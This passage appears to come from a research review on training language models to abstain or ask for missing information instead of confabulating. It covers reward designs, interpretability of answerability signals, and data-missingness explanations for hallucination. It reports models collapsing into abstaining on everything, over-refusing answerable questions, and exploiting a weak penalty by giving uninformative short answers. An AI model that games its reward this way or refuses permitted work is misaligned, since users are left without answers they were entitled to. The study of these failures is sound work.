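| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The abstention scores below the two-way average of −0.5 but above the three-way average of −0.25, so only the three-way reward makes it more likely. With two right answers and one wrong, the three-way average would be +0.25 and the abstention would become less likely. The three-way reward therefore favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

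Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG and tested it on four collections, giving it retrieved documents each time. These are the averages:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward prevented 29 errors for every 8 right answers lost. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. It did worst on MuSiQue's multi-step questions, where it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

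The choice of grader mattered as much as the scores. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple matching rule, the trained model answered no questions correctly and abstained on about 96% of CRAG. They attribute this to the rule's less reliable signal. If the rule marks many right answers as wrong, abstaining becomes the safest response.

### Collapse into abstention

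A three-way reward can also fail when the grader is good. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used one to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Early in training, abstention rose quickly and correct answers became rarer. When the model was updated after every 64 questions, rather than every 128 or 256, it soon abstained on everything. At that point all the responses in a group score the same, so every advantage is zero and the model can't learn to answer again.

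Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. At the start of training, most of the groups that affected abstention were of this kind, because the model knew few of the answers. In such a group, abstention has a positive advantage whenever it scores above an error. Lowering the score for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 would make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer questions it is capable of answering.

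KARL scores abstention separately for each question. The model responds to each question eight times. If at least one response is correct, abstentions score −1, the same as errors. If none is correct, abstentions score +1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this rule. The other half use a binary reward that gives errors and abstentions the same score, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses that contains only those. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's rule.

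| Training, tested on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gives more right answers than the fixed three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), KARL scores 26 points per hundred questions and the three-way reward 23. If the penalty is three times as large, KARL scores −7 and the three-way reward about 0. KARL's rule encourages the model to answer whenever one attempt in eight succeeds, which is too low a success rate when errors are heavily penalized. The advantage was clearer on biomedical questions, where KARL raised right answers from 39.0% to 57.7% and wrong ones from 4.0% to 9.5%.

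The mixture in the first stage is necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-way reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior because there were no abstentions left to reward.

### Adjusting the credit for abstention

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's success on each question to adjust the credit for abstaining. It keeps the three-way scores, computes the advantages as usual, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This adds 1 when every attempt fails and subtracts 1 when every attempt succeeds.

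The adjustment comes after the advantages are computed because changing the score would also shift the group's average, which would weaken the credit for the few right answers on hard questions. In a test, changing the score directly lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

The methods differ in how hard they push for or against abstention. This table gives the advantage of the single abstention in three groups of four responses:

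| Other responses in the group | Two-way | Three-way | TIAR | KARL, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.63 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.63 | −1.00 |

KARL lowers the threshold so that a single right answer counts against abstaining. TIAR keeps it at 50% and strengthens the incentives on both sides, including the incentive to abstain in groups with no right answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to that incentive. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps and did not report a collapse, so their experiment is weak evidence about longer training.

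The gains over the fixed three-way reward are small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR balanced correct and unnecessary abstentions better than the fixed reward on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, about as many as expected by chance. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. Applying 30% of the adjustment did worse than applying all or none of it, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

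### How much an abstention should earn

If a right answer scores +1, an error −1 and an abstention r, a model should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models at several values of r, using medical entrance exam questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Score for abstaining (r) | Answer if p exceeds | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
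|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything if its overall accuracy is above the threshold and nothing if it is below. Granite came close to doing this. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer, and it switched to abstaining between the thresholds of 37.5% and 50%. When the threshold is above such a model's accuracy, always abstaining is the best policy available rather than a training accident. Qwen started with 67.5% right and was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. At the highest reward for abstaining, it abstained on 41% of the questions and got 82% of the others right.

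Even so, training did not improve Qwen's score at L = 1. With the "I don't know" option but no training, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, for a score of 38, the same as after training at r = +0.3. Training helped only when a wrong answer lost more points than a right answer gained. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After reinforcement learning at r = −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model on medical questions, with "I don't know" as the response to a random 30%, before reinforcement learning at r = −0.5. This model got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong. Per 100 problems, that was 31 fewer right answers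 and 8 fewer wrong ones than with reinforcement learning alone.

### Stopping to ask

When a tenant forgets to attach the lease, the useful response is to ask for it. In *Pause or Fabricate?* (April 2026), Qiu, Wu and colleagues presented GRIL, a method that trains models to make such requests. To make problems incomplete, they deleted a sentence containing a number from each of many mathematics problems, then used a language model to check that what remained was unsolvable. Half the training problems were incomplete and half were complete.

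Each problem became a conversation of up to four turns. If the model reported that information was missing, the training program supplied the deleted sentence so the model could solve the problem. If the model answered an incomplete problem, the program responded that the answer was wrong. Noticing the gap counted for 30% of the reward, and this part halved with each turn before the model asked. Solving the problem counted for the other 70%. Asking for information on a complete problem incurred a penalty.

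| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| The same, told that information may be missing | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned on example conversations | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| The same, GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on example conversations | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRIL | 88.0% | 73.5% |

Warning the small model about missing information was enough alone to produce almost half the improvement in noticing gaps. The larger model noticed gaps slightly better after fine-tuning than after GRIL, but GRIL made it better at using the missing sentence once it was supplied.

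Models trained with GRIL were selective about when they asked for missing information. On a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of the small model's reports of missing information were correct. Its accuracy on complete grade-school problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7%, though ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics might have raised it too. After training, the models also noticed more gaps in altered general-knowledge questions.

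The training conditions were easier than real use. The program could always supply the missing information, and a rejected answer gave the model a hint that few users would give. Qiu and colleagues also tested simulated users who replied "I don't know" when asked. The small model's success rate in these conversations rose from 62.5% to 86.7%.

### Checking answers against documents

All these methods need a reference answer or a known gap. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) instead uses a reward that works for long responses to ordinary requests, called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A program retrieves web pages about the request, and a second model looks for contradictions between them and the response. The response scores 0 if the model finds any and 1 otherwise.

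An abstention contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer. By itself, this reward would favour abstaining on every question. A separate penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour keeps the model answering. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses.

Training with a suitable penalty cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on a hard science exam. When Chen and colleagues required the model to answer every question, its accuracy stayed within a point of the original on both tests, so the training had not erased what it knew. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

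This reward can miss confabulation because it penalises only claims that the retrieved pages contradict. If a model invents a $300 deposit for a private lease, no web page is likely to contradict it, and the response scores 1.

### The share of absence cases and the reward for abstaining

Several of these experiments change one of the two levers while holding the other fixed:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | Result |
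|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Unanswerable share, 0% to 50% | Reward | Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from under 20% to 95% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Gao and colleagues | Difficulty of the training questions | Reward | Abstention was 39% after hard questions and 0.5% after easy ones |
| Qiu and colleagues | Incomplete share, 30% to 50% | Reward | The model noticed 87% to 97% of gaps, with no steady trend |
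| Wei and colleagues | Score for abstaining, −0.5 to +0.5 | Data | Abstention rose from 15% to 34% |
| Jha and colleagues | Score for abstaining, −0.5 to +0.3 | Data | Abstention rose from 0% to 100% (Granite) and 41% (Qwen) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Weight on noticing the gap, 20% to 40% | Data | The model noticed 91% to 93% of gaps |

The two results from Qiu and colleagues are too close to rank. They report results for their standard settings several times, and the detection rate ranges from 90.8% to 95.5%, so differences of a few points could be chance.

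Gao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that rewarding abstention is not enough. They used KARL's rule, which gives a large reward for abstaining, but trained on questions that the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time. The model almost never got every answer in a group wrong, so it was almost never rewarded for abstaining. After training, it was wrong on 51% of the test questions. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, abstention was rewarded on 1% of the problems, which was too few to change the larger Qwen model much. Their comparison of 0% with 10% unanswerable problems is less clear evidence, because abstention is never rewarded at 0%, so adding unanswerable problems changes both whether it is rewarded and how often.

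The right score for abstaining depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues prefer a score of 0 over +0.5 because it gave the better result on CRAG when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1). The model trained with 0 got 56.6% of questions right and 19.4% wrong, compared with 50.5% and 15.8% for the model trained with +0.5. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points (L = 3), the +0.5 model does better, with a net score of about +3 compared with −2. The threshold formula predicts this, since an abstention score of +0.5 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, which is the best threshold at L = 3.

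Raising the score for abstaining can make a model more cautious about facts it doesn't know, because it learns from its own failed attempts where to abstain. It doesn't learn from those failures to check whether a document, such as a lease, is attached. To learn that, it needs training prompts from which something is missing, as in the experiments by Shi and Qiu, and complete prompts on which abstaining loses points.

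## What happens inside a model that should abstain

When a model answers a request for information it wasn't given, the answer alone can't show whether the model failed to detect that the information was missing or detected this and answered anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these two failures by measuring activity inside the model. If the model failed to detect the missing information, training examples with absent information would have to teach it to detect the absence as well as to act on it.

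### Reading a signal and testing it

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether activations indicate that a question is unanswerable, researchers record them for many answerable and unanswerable questions and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) reports that probes worked even when the models went on to answer the unanswerable questions.

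A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see if its response changes.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used activations both to detect unanswerable questions and to change whether a model abstained. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions about short passages. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a "direction" from the first group to the second. Measuring how far a question's activations lay along this direction identified 84% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma. Adding enough of the direction made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to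 answer even when the passage was insufficient. Every prompt told the model to abstain if the passage lacked the answer, so the experiment shows what models can detect when told to check.

### Recognising a name

When a model has to answer from memory, one useful clue to whether it should abstain is whether it recognises the person or thing in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition in Gemma 2, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

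They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-entity feature.

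These features also affected whether the model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before chat training, and they suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, examples of admitting ignorance taught the model to refuse by using a distinction it had already learned between known and unknown entities.

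Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has a related mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested it with the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Without the chat format, the model gave the made-up answer "pickleball". When they asked for the same information as a chat question, it apologised and replied that it had no record of him. The researchers traced this reply to "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in every chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport at random.

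This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it could not name a paper.

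The explanation is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be very strong. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from those successes. Recognising names would also help little with a lease, since "pet deposit" is a familiar phrase whether or not the lease has a clause about it.

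### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen and colleagues studied the choice between answering and abstaining more directly, in ten open models and on questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and defined

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

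A positive margin means the model favours answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average was 0.811, and scores ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue.

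The models therefore contained information about answerability, which is why Nguyen and colleagues attribute the models' preference for answering 27% of the unanswerable questions to a failure of control. But an AUROC of 0.811 means that almost one in five pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question is ranked in the wrong order, so some of those errors could come from a weak signal rather than a failure to use it.

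They next looked for the parts of each model that set the margin. A model's final activations are the sum of contributions from its attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The researchers shortlisted 72 to 87 of these components per model and gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then repeated the tuning under two opposing pressures:

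- **Pressure towards 0:** components whose dials stayed up are "commitment-promoting".
- **Pressure towards 1:** components whose dials stayed down are "abstention-promoting".

Together these make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 2% to 12% of a model's components. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered the others in the first 60% of the layers. On average, the margin rose until about 80% of the way through, even for questions the model declined. It then fell sharply for those questions, but kept rising for a while on the unanswerable questions that the model answered. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as an early push towards answering, followed by a correction that is often too small.

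Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised over-abstention from 32% to 42%. The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. The tuning sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component can count as abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards answering on both. Removing either group mostly turned abstentions into answers, although the name "commitment-promoting" suggests that removing that group would reduce answers. The evidence that these components affect abstention is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two groups work against each other.

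### What the small classifier gained

Adding up the contributions discards information, because very different combinations can produce the same margin. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose between answering and abstaining based on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than using the margin alone. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit gained almost nothing.

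The average hides large differences between datasets. The published accuracy and recall figures imply these error rates on the test questions:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered: margin → classifier | Answerable questions declined: margin → classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

About four-fifths of the overall gain came from declining fewer answerable questions. The classifier prevented many unsupported answers only on KUQ, whose unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows. It prevented few on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is missing from a passage, and on MuSiQue it allowed more than twice as many unsupported answers. These results support the idea that models use their internal information badly, but much of the information they failed to use was about when they could safely answer.

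### What absence cases might teach

If a model already detects missing information, training it on a few such cases might be enough to change its behaviour. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested this by training Qwen3 models on a single problem. The model must work out the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, but is given only the rate after the sixteenth minute and not the rate before it.

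The method uses two copies of the same model. One receives the problem with an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and otherwise abstain. The other receives only the problem and generates 32 responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. Li and Gu repeated this ten times, then tested the trained copy, without the instruction, on 744 questions about mathematics, history and science. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

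| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| None, with the instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| 1,120 problems, with and without gaps | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| The payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| The payphone problem with the missing rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |

Restoring the missing sentence to the payphone problem removed the entire gain, so the gain depended on the problem being incomplete. That one problem is unlikely to have taught the model to recognise missing information in history or graduate-level science, and probes detected missing premises about equally well before and after training. Training instead changed how the model acted. Before training, the model still gave an answer more than 40% of the time after pointing out a missing premise in its written reasoning. Training cut that rate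 nearly tenfold.

Part of the improvement may simply come from the model finishing its reasoning more often. A response counted as correct only if the model finished its reasoning, and training roughly halved the length of that reasoning on unanswerable questions.

The choice of problem also mattered. Li and Gu tried six other problems with gaps. Four raised abstention to between 80% and 83%, but two left it below 50%. The instruction had barely changed the model's probabilities for those two, so the other copy had little to learn. A problem with a gap seems useful for this kind of training when the model would notice the gap if told to look, but otherwise answers anyway.

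Other results fit the same account. The models that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained on invented terms seemed to change mainly in their last layers. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that models answering questions about images also distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions internally but don't act on the difference. Turning that internal signal into an explicit decision before the model wrote its response improved its abstentions and its answers.

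### Where the signal is weak

Training a model to use a signal won't help if the signal is missing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the signal is missing when a wrong answer comes from a strong association. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. It would use the same association to answer correctly that he studied there.

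One study collected wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and blocked the model's attention to the subject's name to measure how much its output depended on the name. The output depended strongly on the name in 1,406 cases and did not in 7,381. The best probe distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.93 when the output did not depend strongly on the name, but only 0.69 when it did.

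Fine-tuning had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of the model to refuse questions that had produced weakly associated errors, and another to refuse questions that had produced strongly associated errors. Both copies also trained on correct answers. The first copy refused 82% of new questions of the kind it was trained to refuse, while the second refused only 33% of its kind. The first also refused 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly. Strongly associated errors were most common on popular subjects, where a user may have the least reason to suspect a mistake. A model that has seen many leases with a $300 deposit might make the same kind of error, although this experiment covered only facts from memory.

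A probe can also seem to detect ignorance when it is responding to the topic or date of a question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers given only the question's text and category. Both predicted whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was more accurate than the best classifier by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. For Llama 3.2 3B the difference was 2.2 points, which could be chance.

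All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and almost all of those questions named a year. It never refused the older questions, even obscure ones that it mostly got wrong, so its refusals seem to reflect the date more than a lack of knowledge. An intervention could make Qwen begin every response with the opening of a refusal, but Qwen completed the refusal in only about a third of them and went back to answering in the rest.

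Even if a model's activations carry a real signal, they may add little to what can be detected from its outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an output-based detector raised its AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) suggests that a model can also confabulate because it misinterprets the question and answers a different one. If that other question has an answer, the model might show no sign that anything is missing.

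### Small models and doubtful labels

Most of these experiments use open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where the small classifier gained 6.3 points on two new datasets. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, which may detect missing information better or act on it more often.

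Questionable labels in the datasets also limit the conclusions. When Lavi and colleagues examined questions that their method had misclassified, they found that 26% had the wrong label. Both of the detailed examples from Nguyen and colleagues are debatable too. One question, labelled unanswerable, asks whether data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and the model reasonably answered "yes". The other asks whose key figures returned to parliament, although the passage reports that many of Labour's did not. The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the premise, but the researchers counted this as a failure to abstain.

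Nguyen and colleagues also did not compare their classifier with one that reads only the question. Their classifier's largest gain was on KUQ, where the topic alone can suggest that nobody knows the answer. Matched pairs with the same question would be a stricter test.

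## Whether the way data went missing predicts hallucination

Measurements inside a model can show that it ignored the fact that information was missing, but they don't explain why it gave one answer rather than another. The second hypothesis is that models invent the kinds of things people tend to write down, which would explain the choice. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by changing how often facts appear in training data, asking models about medical images that nobody attached, and editing the reports that models learn from.

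### What each mechanism predicts

Each missingness mechanism predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Mechanism | What should predict errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | How rarely a fact appears | The model makes more mistakes about buildings that appear once than about those that appear ten times |
| Missing depending on observed data (MAR) | Rarity, plus traits visible in the question, such as topic or fame | It makes more mistakes about small landlords' buildings, because their tenants rarely post |
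| Missing depending on the unrecorded value (MNAR) | Rarity and visible traits, plus the missing value itself | It invents deposits for buildings that have none, because tenants post mainly when a landlord charges them |

We would expect models to make more mistakes about rare facts under all three mechanisms, so finding that they do doesn't favour any of them. Evidence for MAR would have to show that errors vary by topic or fame among facts that appear equally often. Evidence for MNAR would have to show that, even among similar subjects, the values models invent lean towards the kind that gets recorded.

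A model's lean toward one answer doesn't prove that its training data was recorded selectively, because selective recording and real rarity can leave identical text, which would produce the same model. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, a model trained on the records would guess that nearly every new building charges a deposit. It would often be wrong if people rarely recorded the lack of a deposit, but nearly always right if few buildings lacked one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to learn the true shares from another source.

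### How often a fact appears

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training data (singletons). Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

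If a director made two films, a bigram model describing one of them can follow the director's name with the genre of the other. In a training set of fixed size, repeating records more often leaves fewer different films to mix up, so the experiment changed the variety of the records as well as the share of singletons.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant less hallucination. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40% in the smallest T5 model, without making its recall of facts less accurate. In both GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theory allows for such effects, because repetition makes a model miscalibrated,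 but it doesn't predict which timing will help.

Larger models show a similar link. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once in the training data. Raising this share led both models to propose more formulas that exactly matched real materials absent from the training data. It also increased hallucinations in gpt-oss-20b, the only model in which they measured them.

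This helps explain why the same statistic can predict both hallucinations and discoveries. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a guess would almost never be correct. Chemistry has patterns, so some unseen formulas are much more plausible than others. If the model guesses among candidates that each have an even chance of being real, it should make one discovery for every hallucination.

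Uzunoglu and colleagues also controlled for variety by building training sets of 10,000 examples that each contained 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the share of singletons, but the experiment did not test whether hallucinations did too. The link between singletons and discoveries disappeared when the model trained on its second-stage data three or five times instead of once, which made it less well calibrated.

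In all these experiments, the researchers varied how rare facts were without regard to whether the facts recorded a presence or an absence. The results support the prediction that rarity matters, but they can't show whether the reason for the rarity also matters.

Comparing famous and obscure people is an obvious way to test the MAR prediction, but famous people also appear more often in text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of frequency. A similar problem affects medical evidence. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), the model RadTex wrote reports on chest X-rays, and when it named a condition, it was more often right if the condition was common in its training data. The model may have learned the rare conditions less well. But when few patients have a condition, false alarms make up a larger share of the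 diagnoses of that condition, even if the model recognises every condition equally well.

### Which diagnosis a model invents

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested which diagnoses Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to invent when the image they are asked about is missing. Vohra told each model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, but attached none. The prompt, adapted from the Mirage study of missing images, mentioned a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole, and usually gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to answer by filling in a form, which allowed them to leave the diagnosis blank.

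*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), an account from Vohra's university, Carnegie Mellon, reports that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses. Vohra's figures imply that this average combines very different rates: about half for GPT-5.4, about 4% for Claude and less than 1% for Gemini.

The invented diagnosis depended heavily on the patient's description. Each cell in this table shows the most common diagnosis and its share of 100 responses. Melanoma is a skin cancer, and sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

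| Patient | Image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | Skin mole | None | Harmless mole, 16% |
| White man, 65 | Skin mole | Melanoma, 94% | Melanoma, 40% |
| White woman, 65 | Skin mole | Melanoma, 5% | Melanoma, 30% |
| Black man, 32 | Chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 43% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| Black woman, 32 | Chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis, 13% | Sarcoidosis, 77% |
| White man, 32 | Chest X-ray | None | Collapsed lung, 54% |

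Sapio cites estimates that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma, and that the United States has fewer than 200,000 cases of sarcoidosis at any time. Disease is more common among people whose doctors order a scan than in the general population, but 94% and 77% are still implausibly high.

Selective publication could produce this lean. If journals and textbooks describe a young Black patient's chest X-ray mainly when it shows sarcoidosis, a model's training data will include few such patients with normal scans, and those scans would be missing not at random (MNAR). One of Claude's answers gave the diagnosis as "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)", which fits this explanation.

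Real differences in prevalence between groups of patients could also contribute. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and in the United States sarcoidosis is more common in Black adults. A model that always names the disease that best fits a description could turn a modest difference in prevalence into a large difference in its answers. Vohra notes that the experiment can't separate bias in the training text from real prevalence. The prompt may also have added to the lean, because asking for a diagnosis suggests there is something to find.

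The invented answers didn't always favor disease. For every group of 32-year-olds with a mole, GPT-5.4's most common answer was that the mole was harmless, which is usually true.

Prevalence and publication may explain which disease a model names, but they don't fully explain why it names one at all. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" for the 65-year-old white man, Claude went from answering melanoma 94% of the time to declining every time. The same change barely affected GPT-5.4 in the case Vohra tested. In 62 of the 94 original melanoma responses, Claude gave the diagnosis even though its reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing.

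Controlled experiments show that selective recording can create this kind of bias. In the exam experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, the model's guesses on unfamiliar questions shifted towards the letters that were more common in its training answers. *BiasICL* (2025) found a related effect in three commercial models that assessed real medical images. The models' answers were biased towards whichever label was most common among the examples in the prompt.

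To find out whether publication explains Vohra's results, researchers could count how often each diagnosis appears in published cases and how often doctors make it in similar patients. If the frequencies of the diagnoses the models invent are closer to the published frequencies than to the clinical ones, selective recording is the more likely cause.

### Reports that mention scans the model never saw

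Chest X-ray reports allow a more direct test, because researchers can change what the model learns to write. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write that something is "unchanged" or "new". Many developers have trained report-writing models on the current image and the finished report, without the earlier scan. The model then learns to write comparisons with scans it hasn't seen. Something similar would happen if a model saw only the first page of each nine-page lease but learned from answers by lawyers who had read the whole lease.

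In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched a large public collection of radiology reports for 18 words that suggest a comparison. At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports, although this overstates how many refer to earlier scans, because phrases such as "degenerative changes" also count. They trained a program to delete references to earlier scans, which cut the number of these words by 68%, and then retrained an existing report-generation system on the edited reports.

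The retrained system's reports were slightly closer to a set of reference reports, but experts had removed the comparisons from those references too. The system also assembles its reports from existing text, so with fewer comparisons in the collection, it had fewer to copy. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that write their own text.

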